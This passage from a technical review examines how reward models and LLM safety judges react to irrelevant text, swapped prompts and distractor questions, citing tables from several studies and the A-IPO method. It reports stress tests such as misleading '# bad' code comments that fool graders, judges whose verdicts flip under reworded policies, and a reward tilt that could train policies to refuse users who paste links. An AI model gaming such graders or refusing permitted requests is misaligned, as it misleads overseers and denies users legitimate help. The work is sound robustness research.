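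The effect size is the average drop in probability divided by the standard deviation of the drops. A model whose probabilities fall by 0.10 on average with a standard deviation of 0.20 has an effect size of 0.5. So does one whose probabilities fall by 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, although hardly anyone would notice that drop in use. An effect size of 0.5 therefore means that the drop is fairly consistent across pairs, but the drop can be tiny. Rises and drops can also cancel out in the average, as they can in accuracy. If the probabilities fall by 0.3 for half the pairs and rise by 0.3 for the other half, the effect size is zero.

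On the chat pairs, the effects of an appended username or link ranged from nothing to about 0.5:

| Reward model | Username | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM, 34B | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 72B | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct, 70B | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1, 8B | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 0.27 | 0.25 |
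| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias, 8B | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Model size is a poor predictor of how much a model changes. Some of the large models hardly changed and some 8B models changed the most, but URM, which has 8 billion parameters, was almost unaffected, and the smallest model in the InternLM2 family changed the least.

Twelve of the 26 models lost a statistically significant amount of confidence when the username was added, and 13 did when the link was added. These results look worse than those of Wu and colleagues but are compatible with them. InternLM2 20B, which both groups tested, lost about 1 point of accuracy from either addition in one study and showed effects of about 0.25 in the other. The datasets differ, but this pattern would be expected if a username shrinks many margins a little and pushes few below zero.

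### Edits to the response

Zang and colleagues conclude that edits to the responses are the greater risk. On the chat pairs, these edits caused a significant loss of confidence in 66 of 130 tests (26 models and five edits), against 41 of 130 for edits to the prompt. The totals conceal large differences, though:

| Edit | Models with a significant loss, of 26 |
|---|---|
| Prompt: extra quotation marks | 2 |
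| Prompt: odd spacing around punctuation | 3 |
| Prompt: username | 12 |
| Prompt: link | 13 |
| Prompt: typos | 11 |
| Response: synonyms | 20 |
| Response: translation | 22 |
| Response: translation with added structure | 11 |
| Response: headings and lists | 9 |
| Response: greater length | 4 |

Synonyms and translations did the most harm, while greater length affected fewer models than a username did. It's also less clear that the models were wrong to change their scores, because rewriting a response can make a correct answer incorrect, which adding a username can't do. In one example from Zang and colleagues, the short response gives the 23rd of a month as a Tuesday, and the lengthened version gives it as a Wednesday. In another, the original calls a Danish pork dish "roast beef", and the version with synonyms drops the mistake. Some of the lost confidence may therefore be a reasonable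 reaction to a worse chosen response or a better rejected one.

Wu and colleagues give a clearer example of irrelevant text in the response. They added the comment "# bad" after every line of correct Python code and "# good" after every line of faulty code. The comments don't change how the programs run, but accuracy fell from 70–99% to 10–63%. When "# bad" was on every line of both programs, no model lost more than 20 points. Most of the drop therefore came from labels contradicting the code, which is closer to deceiving the models than to adding irrelevant text.

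### A tilt toward refusing

Usernames and links had little effect on mathematics and code, where either one significantly reduced the confidence of at most four of the 26 models. The effects were largest on the safety pairs, which contain requests that a model should accept and requests that it should refuse.

| Reward model | Accept: username | Accept: link | Refuse: username | Refuse: link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
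| URM-LLaMa-3, 8B | 0.89 | 0.90 | −0.36 | −0.49 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 0.87 | 0.58 | −0.89 | −0.73 |
| GRM-distill, 8B | 0.69 | 0.42 | −0.23 | −0.07 |
| UltraRM, 13B | 0.58 | 1.11 | −0.13 | −0.47 |

The same meaningless text made these models less confident in the right response to acceptable requests and more confident in the right response to unacceptable ones. Both shifts would occur if the text raised the scores of refusals relative to other responses, since refusing is wrong in the first case and right in the second. The Bradley–Terry loss is sensitive to this kind of interaction between distractor and response, and a policy trained on such scores could learn to refuse people who paste in a link. Llama-3.1-Instruct 70B did not follow the pattern. Adding a username had almost no effect on its confidence for acceptable requests and lowered it for unacceptable ones, with an effect of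 0.31.

The permutation test detects only losses of confidence, so an effect of −0.89 counts as no risk. That makes sense for an auditor who wants to find harm on one set of pairs, but an effect of −0.89 violates invariance as much as an effect of 0.89 does.

### From unstable scores to worse policies

To test whether a loss of confidence leads to a worse policy, Zang and colleagues chose ten of their reward models, five with low risk on the chat pairs and five with high risk. With each one, they trained two policies from the same 8B Llama 3 model using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. One policy trained on clean data, and the other on prompts with the five edits mixed in and instructions that steered the model toward responses in the altered styles. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' responses on logic, accuracy and depth.

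The higher a reward model's risk, the less often the policy from the altered environment won against its counterpart from the clean environment. The rank correlation between risk and win rate was −0.881, where −1 means a perfectly reversed order. The change in a reward model's accuracy predicted the win rate poorly, and its correlation of −0.261 could easily be due to chance.

The result supports using confidence as a warning sign, but it is based on only ten models. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about −0.97 to −0.56 for the first correlation and from −0.77 to 0.44 for the second, so the intervals overlap. Picking models from the two ends of the risk scale also tends to produce a stronger correlation than a random sample would. Each win rate is based on 100 prompts, so it is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

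The experiment shows very little about distractors in particular. The altered environment combined usernames and links with typos, odd formatting, translations, longer responses and other changes, so measuring how much of the harm came from irrelevant text in the prompt would require a run with only the usernames and links. The experiment also doesn't show whether a policy answers a distractor, because a username contains nothing to answer. Wang and colleagues' ATTACK-PREF benchmark uses unrelated questions, which can be answered, but it tests policies.

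### Flips that cancel out

Neither group of researchers reports how many individual pairs changed in each direction. Zhang and colleagues made a similar count for language models that answer questions. They put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, each a random string of three to eight letters, in front of questions from four benchmarks. For each question, they sampled 20 answers without the extra text and 20 with it, spread across ten different versions of the text.

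Let $\Delta_i$ now be the change in the share of correct answers to question $i$. The usual measure of robustness is the average of $\Delta_i$. Zhang and colleagues add two others: instability, the average of $|\Delta_i|$, and worst-tail degradation, the average drop among the 10% of questions with the largest drops. Suppose five out of 100 questions go from always right to always wrong, five go from always wrong to always right, and the rest don't change. The average change is zero, the instability is 10%, and the worst-tail degradation is 50%.

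Because the models sample their answers, both new measures would come out above zero even if the nonsense had no effect. The researchers estimate this noise by drawing pretend "before" and "after" groups from the answers without extra text, and they subtract it. These are the results for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy before | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
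|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

In the clearest case, GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its accuracy on the worst tenth of the questions fell by almost 20 points.

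The affected questions differed from model to model. The correlation between two models' changes in performance averaged 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, so a tester can't use one model to find the fragile questions for another. Ambiguous wording didn't predict the changes either. A model's uncertainty about a question somewhat predicted the size of the change, but not its direction.

Nonsense words are an artificial distractor, so Zhang and colleagues also tried random web pages, random tokens and a history of 20 other questions with the model's answers. Every kind caused flips. With GPT-5.4, the question history caused the most instability on both benchmarks they compared, perhaps because it looks most like the task. Of these tests, it is the most similar to the question about elephants, although here the model had already answered the extra questions.

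Most of these runs had the models' reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its steps before answering, its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.4, but going from medium to high effort did not reduce its worst-tail degradation further. Training on preferences may reduce robustness. In published checkpoints of the open Olmo 3 models, both measures rose after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO, even as accuracy improved.

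None of these tests measures a reward model. Reward models usually start from language models of this kind, so similar flips are likely, but irrelevant text may affect scoring two given responses more or less than it affects producing an answer. A tester could find out by applying the same two measures to the Bradley–Terry probabilities that Zang and colleagues already compute.

### Models that write their verdicts

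Zang and colleagues note that their statistic needs continuous scores and is less well suited to models that only name a winner. For those models, testers count how many verdicts change. Most of the 2026 tests concern safety judges, which are language models that read a request or a record of an AI agent's actions and label it safe or unsafe.

The most reassuring result comes from Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They gave 13 judges prompts with recent slang or local references, along with a short explanation of the unfamiliar terms. In a second condition, they paired each prompt with an explanation written for a different prompt. On the prompts with recent slang, the right explanation raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. This score combines the share of unsafe prompts a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.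 The wrong explanation caused no notable drop.

An average F1 score can hide changed verdicts, just as average accuracy can. When given an explanation, the judges kept their verdicts on more than 70% of the multilingual prompts but may have changed them on nearly 30%. The judges that changed their verdicts most often with a relevant explanation also tended to do so with an irrelevant one, so some of the apparent robustness may be inattention. Two other experiments in the study also suggest this. Removing the safety policy from the instructions hardly affected accuracy, and when the researchers rewrote the policy so that more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, only about 5% did.

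*It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tests judges that also take images as input. The judge has to decide about a text accompanied by an irrelevant image, and the guideline says to disregard the image, so the correct label doesn't depend on it. The image made the verdicts less stable and added no useful information.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) edited the safety policy that the judge applies. One edit adds irrelevant details such as version tags and audit timestamps. Others reword the policy or move its exceptions without changing its meaning. They tested four small models of the sort companies use as cheap judges, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

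A judge can give different verdicts on the same input, so a changed verdict may not be caused by the edit. To measure this jitter, Weng and colleagues run the identical prompt three times and count how often two runs differ. After subtracting the jitter, they find that up to 9.1% of verdicts flip when the policy is replaced with a rewrite that three annotators had certified as equivalent. Those rewrites add no irrelevant text, so the figure shows only that a judge's verdict can depend on wording that shouldn't matter.

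They also test sensitivity. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction, so these judges do use the policy. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, flipped no more verdicts under the equivalent rewrites than jitter would explain, but 31% of its flips were on clear-cut cases where the rewrite gave it no reason to change its verdict.

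## Whether reward models use the prompt at all

A reward model that ignores the prompt passes any test that only adds a distractor to the prompt, so a fair test also has to change the user's request.

Suppose three reward models each score a rule for even numbers and a rule for odd numbers. The table shows each model's score for the even rule minus its score for the odd rule under three prompts.

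| Model | Prompt asks about "even" | "Even", plus the elephants | Prompt asks about "odd" | Distractor test | Intent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Pass | Fail |
| Reacts to everything | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Fail | Pass |
| Follows the intent | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | Pass | Pass |

All three models rank the two rules correctly under the original prompt, so ordinary accuracy can't distinguish them. Adding the elephants exposes only the model that reacts to everything. Changing "even" to "odd" reverses the correct ranking, so it exposes only the model that ignores the prompt, whose ranking stays the same. That model would score exactly 50% on a test set made up entirely of such opposed prompts.

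### Removing the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models that grade mathematics. These models learn from solutions labeled correct or incorrect rather than from preference pairs, and their score estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Three are process reward models, which score a solution step by step, and the researchers used the score of the last step. The fourth is an outcome reward model, which scores the solution as a whole. The questions came from five datasets, ranging from school word problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (OlympiadBench).

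For each question, the researchers sampled 32 solutions, scored them with a 1.5-billion-parameter process model, edited the input and scored them again. Deleting the question changed the scores least. Pairing the solutions with a different question changed them more, and replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K. Deleting half of a solution's steps also tended to change the scores more than deleting the question.

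Xu and colleagues plot these changes without stating averages, but a second experiment shows what the edits cost in accuracy. A language model wrote eight solutions to each question, and the reward model picked one. These are average accuracies over four datasets, in percent:

| Reward model | No reward model | Question intact | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 outcome model, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
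| Llama 3.1 process model, 8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |

The outcome model added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it. The Skywork models chose among solutions from a stronger model, which left less room for improvement, so differences of a point or less in their rows may be noise. With 16 solutions to choose from, deleting the question raised the 7B model's accuracy on one dataset from 39.3% to 41.9%.

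Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent, and that their understanding of the question has been overstated. The last column is evidence against this. A model that ignored the question would pick the same solutions whichever question it received, and so would keep its whole gain, but three of the four models lost all of theirs.

That loss isn't a defect either. All eight solutions are presumably wrong answers to the substituted question, so even a perfect reward model would have no reason to favor the one that solves the original. Changing the numbers in a question likewise makes most correct solutions incorrect, so their scores should fall. The researchers measured the absolute size of each score change, which doesn't show whether the scores fell or rose.

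### A part fixed by the response

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a general-purpose reward model, on preference pairs from two of its training datasets. They replaced each prompt with random others and recomputed the reward margins, which stayed centered near the original ones.

They blame the Bradley–Terry loss. Nearly every pair in a dataset has its own two responses, so a model can lower the loss by learning to tell responses apart, without using the prompt. To measure how far this has gone, they split the reward into two parts,

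$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y),$$

where $r_2$, the prompt-free reward, depends on the response alone and $r_1$, the prompt-related reward, is the rest. Since only margins affect the preference, they split the margin: $m(x) = m_1(x) + m_2$ for a given pair of responses.

Any value of $m_2$ would satisfy this equation, so the split needs another condition. Mao and colleagues treat each preference as a weighted coin flip. They require the prompt-related coin to carry no information about which response the model prefers on average over prompts, and to be as unpredictable as possible. A coin that comes up heads half the time for every pair of responses meets both demands, which gives

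$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(m(x) - m_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The left side falls as $m_2$ rises, so a binary search finds the answer without a second reward model. The algorithm tries the midpoint of an interval, moves up if the average is above one half and down if it is below, and repeats until the interval is tiny.

Suppose a pair has margins of 10, −1, −1 and −1 under four equally likely prompts. The search gives $m_2 = -0.31$, a slight general preference for the second response, which wins under three of the four prompts. A plain average would give +1.75 because of the single extreme value, which is why Mao and colleagues reject averaging.

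The result also depends on how much weight each prompt gets. In principle, the weight reflects how likely the prompt is to have produced both responses. For datasets where this can't be computed, Mao and colleagues give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight $p$ and divide the rest among randomly drawn prompts. If a model's margin is 3 under the pair's own prompt and 0 under every other, its preference depends entirely on the prompt. Yet the prompt-free part comes out as 0.2 when $p$ is 0.1, 1.5 when $p$ is 0.5, and 2.8 when $p$ is 0.9. At $p = 1$ the whole margin counts as prompt-free, which Mao and colleagues call a pessimistic estimate. A large prompt-free part therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores the prompt.

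### Training on pairs with a small prompt-free part

Mao and colleagues use the split to decide which pairs to train on. At each step they compute $m_2$ for a batch of pairs, update the model on the pairs below a moving threshold, and return the others to the pool, up to a limited number of times. If $m_2$ is large and positive, the model favors the chosen response regardless of the prompt, and more training on that pair could strengthen this prejudice. If $m_2$ is negative, the model's prejudice favors the rejected response, so training on the pair helps to remove it.

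The first test of the method used pairs from SHP, a dataset of preferences from Reddit, selected so that the longer response won 80% of the time. The average score on RewardBench was 50.6% with ordinary training and 55.8% with the method.

In a second dataset, the preferred response depended on the prompt. They copied half of the SHP pairs, ended each copied prompt with a request for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever suited the originally rejected response, and swapped the labels. A model that used the prompt could learn both versions. Ordinary training instead produced a strong prompt-free preference for the originally rejected responses, and the RewardBench average was 46.4%. Their method reached 51.6% by favoring the original pairs, close to the 52.0% from training without the added copies. RewardBench doesn't test whether the model learned to follow the length instructions.

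On 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, the method raised the RewardBench average from 72% to 82% for a reward model built on Llama 3 8B and from 66% to 75% for one built on Mistral 7B. It also improved policies. When a reward model trained on SHP picked the best of 32 drafts, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.8% to 44.7%. These gains are large, but all of them were measured on responses scored under their own prompts. Repeating the prompt swap on the new reward models would show whether they also depend more on the prompt.

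### Swapped prompts on newer models

The most thorough swap test so far points to much heavier use of the prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how well reward models select responses across prompts, scored responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset under their original prompts and several substitutes. The paraphrases ask for the same thing in other words, and the related tasks ask for something else on a similar subject. The table gives the average size of the score change for paraphrases and the average drop for the other two kinds of substitute, in standard deviations of each model's original scores.

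| Reward model | Paraphrase | Related task | Random prompt | Own prompt beats four random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3), 8B | 0.18 | 2.16 | 3.16 | 99% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1), 8B | 0.23 | 2.55 | 3.60 | 98% |
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.14 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 88% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 0.17 | 1.90 | 3.65 | 99% |
| URM, 8B | 0.20 | 2.16 | 3.25 | 99% |
| DPA, 7B | 0.12 | 1.77 | 3.37 | 94% |

Replacing a prompt with a random one moved the scores 8 to 28 times as much as paraphrasing it did, a paired comparison that a distractor test lacks. A response's own prompt would beat four others 20% of the time by chance, and a model that scored some prompts higher regardless of the response would do no better. When the researchers replaced every response with the same stock reply, the original prompt won 19% to 21% of the time, so the high win rates with the real responses came from the match between prompt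 and response.

One of their substitute prompts resembles the elephant prompt because it asks for more than the original did. Scores fell by 0.67 to 1.19 standard deviations. If a reward model treats the elephants as a real request, a response that gives the correct rule for even numbers but leaves out the elephants might lose a similar amount. Other responses that leave them out would too, so the ranking among these responses need not change.

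The same kind of cancellation could reconcile these results with QRM's steady margins. Suppose two responses giving rules for even numbers score 2.0 and 0.5 under their own prompt, and −1.5 and −3.0 under a request for a snail recipe. Both scores fall by 3.5 because the responses are now off topic, but the margin is still 1.5. For ranking, it matters whether a model still scores the better response higher when the prompt is wrong.

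Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured something close to this on the older HelpSteer dataset, which has four rated responses per prompt. They estimated how steeply a model's score rises with the human helpfulness rating among responses to the same prompt. A value of 0.5 means that the score rises by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation increase in the rating.

| Reward model | Own prompt | One generic instruction | Random prompt |
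|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3), 8B | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1), 8B | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| URM, 8B | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| DPA, 7B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

A model that ignored the prompt would have the same value in every column. Tulu 3, ArmoRM and DPA keep between a third and a half of their slope under a random prompt, so part of each score depends on the response alone. The other three tend to score the lower-rated response higher, perhaps because a better answer to one question is more obviously off topic when paired with another. None of the six behaves as QRM did. QRM may be an unusual model, or it may have partly memorized which responses won, since Mao and colleagues tested it on its own training data.

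The researchers also trained small models, and the results bear on the claim that the Bradley–Terry loss causes reward models to ignore the prompt. They trained one model with that loss and another to predict the ratings, both with 1.7 billion parameters and the same preference pairs. The Bradley–Terry model scored a response higher with its own prompt than with four random ones 95% of the time, compared with 98% for the other model. A random prompt lowered the score by an average of 2.00 standard deviations for the Bradley–Terry model and 2.75 for the other, though differences in training settings explain some of the gap. The loss therefore permits a model to ignore the prompt, but it didn't produce such a model here. Both models ranked about 75% of held-out pairs correctly, so ordinary accuracy didn't reveal the difference in how strongly their scores depended on the prompt.

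A formatting error can make a reward model that uses the prompt appear to ignore it. Leaving out the marker that ends the response shrank URM's drop under random prompts from 3.25 standard deviations to 0.28, and ArmoRM's from 3.64 to 0.68. Swap tests therefore have to use the exact format the model expects.

### When the response gives the prompt away

High accuracy without the prompt is not necessarily a fault, because a response often reveals what the user asked. For example, anyone who reads the solution "The train covers 180 miles in 3 hours, so its average speed is 60 miles per hour" can guess the question and check the division. A reward model that scores this solution well without seeing the question has done what a competent grader would do. It would miss only errors that depend on the question, such as using 180 miles when the distance in the question was 150. This could explain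 why the outcome model in Xu and colleagues' experiment kept 7.4 of its 10.4 points.

However, guessing the prompt from a response isn't enough to tell which response is better. Lu and colleagues found that their decoder, which reconstructs a prompt from a response, distinguished chosen responses from rejected ones with about 50% accuracy, no better than chance. Chosen and rejected responses apparently reveal the prompt about equally well, so a model that ranks them correctly without the prompt must be judging something else about them.

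To find out whether a model uses a prompt that it does have, a tester can cross two prompts with two responses, each response being the better one under its own prompt. The quantity to compute is

$$I = \big[r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_1,y_2)\big] - \big[r(x_2,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big].$$

Anything that depends only on the prompt cancels within each bracket, and anything that depends only on the response cancels between the brackets. If the two prompts are "even" and "odd", $I$ is 0 for the imaginary model that ignores the prompt and 3 for the one that follows the intent. If the prompts differ only in the elephant question, $I$ should be 0, but it is 2 for the model that reacts to everything. The prompts should differ by as little as one word, because otherwise a model could succeed by matching topics.

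The tester then deletes the prompts and scores all the pairs again. Suppose a model uses the prompt when it is present and can guess it when it is missing. Without the prompts, it still does well on ordinary pairs, but its accuracy on the crossed pairs falls to 50%. A model that ignores the prompt scores 50% on the crossed pairs with or without it.

Existing data come close to this design. Xu and colleagues changed the numbers in each question, so their data would only need a second solution that is correct for the new numbers. Mao and colleagues already have pairs in which a sentence about length reverses the label for the same two responses, but they used them for training, not testing.

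## Training a policy on an inferred intent

Developers can try to tell a model which part of a prompt matters rather than rely on it to work that out. A-IPO, the method from Wang and colleagues that supplied the elephant prompt, uses a small classifier to infer what the user wants and passes the result to the policy. Wang and colleagues tested it on prompts containing an unrelated question, so their results are direct evidence about whether a trained policy answers a distractor.

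### From prompt to intent

A-IPO first splits the prompt into sub-questions and looks up Wikipedia passages for them. It then discards statements that fail a fact check. The remaining statements form a context that Wang and colleagues prepare once, before training.

None of these steps removes a distractor. Splitting the elephant prompt gives one question about even numbers and another about elephants, and a search would return passages on both. "Elephants cannot fly" passes the fact check because it is true.

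A language model also uses a series of templates to find candidate intents. It lists the key nouns, names and numbers in the question, suggests eight to ten candidates for each, and removes the implausible ones. It then writes three to five short reasoning steps, a primary intent and any secondary intents. For the question about Ali Khalid's liver disease, the candidates for the name include "Muslim" and "male", though a later template includes a warning against asserting anyone's religion from a name alone. For the elephant prompt, the list would presumably contain both "number" and "elephants". None of the templates includes a check for irrelevant content in the question.

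The classifier has to filter out irrelevant content in the prompt. It is BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. It reads up to 512 tokens of prompt and context combined and assigns a probability to each intent on a fixed list. A trainable table with one vector per intent converts those probabilities into a single vector, which is passed to the policy.

The classifier works well where good labels exist. On REAL-PREF, a benchmark of 7,303 culturally specific prompts that Wang and colleagues also built, it picked the correct intent out of 231 92.2% of the time. The benchmark's template gives a language model an intent and has it write a prompt that hints at that intent, so each label is set before the prompt is written.

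A fixed list with one label per prompt works poorly for users who want both questions answered. Suppose the classifier puts 50% on "wants a rule about numbers" and 50% on "wants facts about animals". The policy then receives the same blended vector whether the user wants both answers or wants only one and the classifier can't tell which. The policy can't distinguish these cases unless the list has an entry for "wants both".

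### The training loss

Both the policy and its reference model now take the intent $\mathcal{I}$ as an input, so DPO's implicit reward $h_\theta$ depends on it, and so does the margin:

$$m_\theta(\mathcal{I}) = h_\theta(x, y_w, \mathcal{I}) - h_\theta(x, y_l, \mathcal{I}).$$

Nobody observes the intent, so the probability of a preference, $P$, is an average over possible intents. The logarithm of an average is hard to train on. Wang and colleagues use variational inference, which replaces this quantity with a lower bound that is easier to compute:

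$$\log P \;\ge\; \sum_{\mathcal{I}} q_\phi(\mathcal{I})\,\log\sigma\big(m_\theta(\mathcal{I})\big) - \text{KL}(q_\phi\,\|\,p).$$

Here $q_\phi$ is the classifier's distribution over intents given the prompt, and $p$ is the prior, the probability of each intent without knowledge of the prompt. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them.

The prior doesn't depend on the prompt, which is odd for a method that infers the intent from the prompt. The penalty grows whenever the classifier uses the text to move its distribution away from the prior. With 231 equally common intents, a classifier that puts all its probability on one intent has a penalty of $\ln 231 = 5.44$ on every prompt. Inferring the intent can reduce the preference loss by at most 0.69, because a policy can always get a loss of $\ln 2$ by setting the margin to zero. If the penalty had its full weight, the total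 loss would therefore be lower if the classifier's distribution stayed close to the prior.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by giving the penalty a weight $\gamma$, for which they tried only 0 and 0.01. At 0.01, certainty costs 0.05, and at 0 it costs nothing. This is sensible, but the result is no longer the bound they derived. The classifier learns mainly from an ordinary classification loss on labeled intents, so the intent is latent only when someone uses the finished model. The full loss for the rest of the training is

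$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{I}\sim q_\phi}\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta(\mathcal{I}))\big]\Big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{sim}(y_w,\mathcal{I}) - \text{sim}(y_l,\mathcal{I})\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(q_\phi\,\|\,p)\big].$$

The middle term, the similarity term, gives the policy no gradient because it is outside the logarithm. Wang and colleagues state that the classification loss and the divergence penalty update the classifier's parameters, so the similarity term seems to train little besides the table of intent vectors, unless the code differs from the description.

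Wang and colleagues also relate their objective to worst-case training, which focuses on the cases a model handles worst, but their formula takes a minimum over distributions of intent where worst-case training would take a maximum. Suppose a pair has a loss of 0.2 if the user wants one answer and 1.6 if the user wants both. Apart from the divergence penalty, the minimum puts all its weight on the intent with the loss of 0.2, while the maximum would put it on the intent with the loss of 1.6. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect A-IPO to protect users with unusual intents, although an experiment could show that it does.

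### A benchmark built from whimsical questions

ATTACK-PREF contains 6,758 items based on MKQA, a collection of factual questions in many languages. A language model takes a question and its answer and writes a fuller version of the question, a one-sentence direct answer, and an unrelated whimsical question with a short answer.

In each preference pair, the chosen response is the original answer and the rejected response is a corrupted version. For the elephant prompt, the chosen response would presumably give the correct rule for even numbers, while the rejected one would digress about elephants. SecAlign, a defense against injected instructions, trains on pairs of a similar form. Wang and colleagues used 5,405 items for training, 676 for testing and the rest for choosing among training runs.

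GPT-4 grades the test responses. The defense success rate is the share of responses that address the main question and ignore the other question. GPT-4 doesn't receive the correct answer from MKQA, so a response that gives the wrong rule for even numbers might pass.

The classifier needs an intent label for every training prompt, but the template for ATTACK-PREF doesn't produce one. The labels could plausibly come from the primary intents that the language model writes in the earlier steps. If that model was given only the original MKQA question, the label identifies which half of the prompt matters, and A-IPO trains with an annotation that DPO doesn't get. If it was given the whole prompt, it had to separate the two questions itself, and the classifier learned to reproduce its separation.

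### A baseline built for disagreement

Wang and colleagues compare A-IPO with four simpler approaches. The first puts three worked examples in the prompt. The second, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the policy to imitate the chosen responses. The third is ordinary DPO, and the fourth is group distributional preference optimization (GDPO), which is the most similar to A-IPO but has a different purpose.

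Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, designed GDPO for questions on which people disagree, such as whether foreign goods are good for a country. When they trained two models with DPO, the margins for majority views grew, while those for minority views stayed negative and fell further, much as the Bradley–Terry algebra would suggest.

Their remedy is to have the policy state a belief $b$ before it writes a response:

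$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_b p_\theta(b \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, b).$$

One part of the loss pulls the predicted beliefs toward their real distribution in the group. The other is a DPO loss that conditions both responses on the belief that goes with the chosen response. In their experiments on opinions, Yao and colleagues used six special tokens for degrees of agreement and took the target distributions from survey answers in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa.

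Of the 100 people who typed the elephant prompt, 80 want only the first answer and 20 want both. GDPO aims for a policy that gives the first answer alone 80% of the time and both answers 20% of the time, which matches the group's preferences. But a randomly chosen user would then get the response they prefer only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time, compared with 80% under a policy that always gave the first answer alone.

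Each prompt in ATTACK-PREF has one reading that counts as right, so there is no disagreement to represent. If the intent labels serve as GDPO's beliefs, GDPO becomes nearly the same method as A-IPO without the similarity term. The main difference is that GDPO trains the policy to predict the belief, while A-IPO uses a separate classifier. Wang and colleagues criticize GDPO for relying on external belief distributions, but their own classifier also relies on labels.

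### Where the gains come from

Wang and colleagues trained GPT2-Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, and Pythia-2.8B, a 2023 model with 2.8 billion. The table gives the defense success rate in percent. Its last rows include two ablations, versions of the method with one part removed.

| Training | GPT2-Large | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 19.4 |
| None, with three examples in the prompt | 31.2 | 33.6 |
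| SFT | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| DPO | 66.8 | 41.1 |
| GDPO | 68.1 | 60.3 |
| A-IPO with a fixed average intent | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| A-IPO without the similarity term | 69.3 | 68.7 |
| A-IPO | 73.5 | 71.6 |

A-IPO scored highest with both models. The paper's summary reports an improvement of up to 52.2 points in defense success, but this compares A-IPO with the untrained Pythia. The improvement over GDPO is 5.4 points for GPT2-Large and 11.3 for Pythia.

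Imitation through SFT accounts for most of the gap between the untrained models and A-IPO, covering 40.2 of 55.7 points for GPT2-Large and 39.4 of 52.2 for Pythia. This is expected, because neither model had learned to follow instructions and every chosen response in the training set answers only the main question. A policy can learn to do the same by imitation, without a separate representation of intent.

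With Pythia, DPO finished 17.7 points below SFT, which is strange because Wang and colleagues use an SFT model as the reference for preference training. This can happen because the loss only requires the chosen response to become more likely relative to the rejected one. If the chosen response becomes ten times less likely and the rejected one a thousand times less likely, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the margin is $0.1 \times \ln 100 = 0.46$. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49 even though the policy has become worse at producing the good answer, and the lost probability can go to any other text. This explanation of the Pythia result is a guess. Comparing A-IPO with SFT instead of DPO avoids the problem, and A-IPO scored 15.5 points above SFT with GPT2-Large and 12.8 above it with Pythia.

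### Whether the inferred intent explains the robustness

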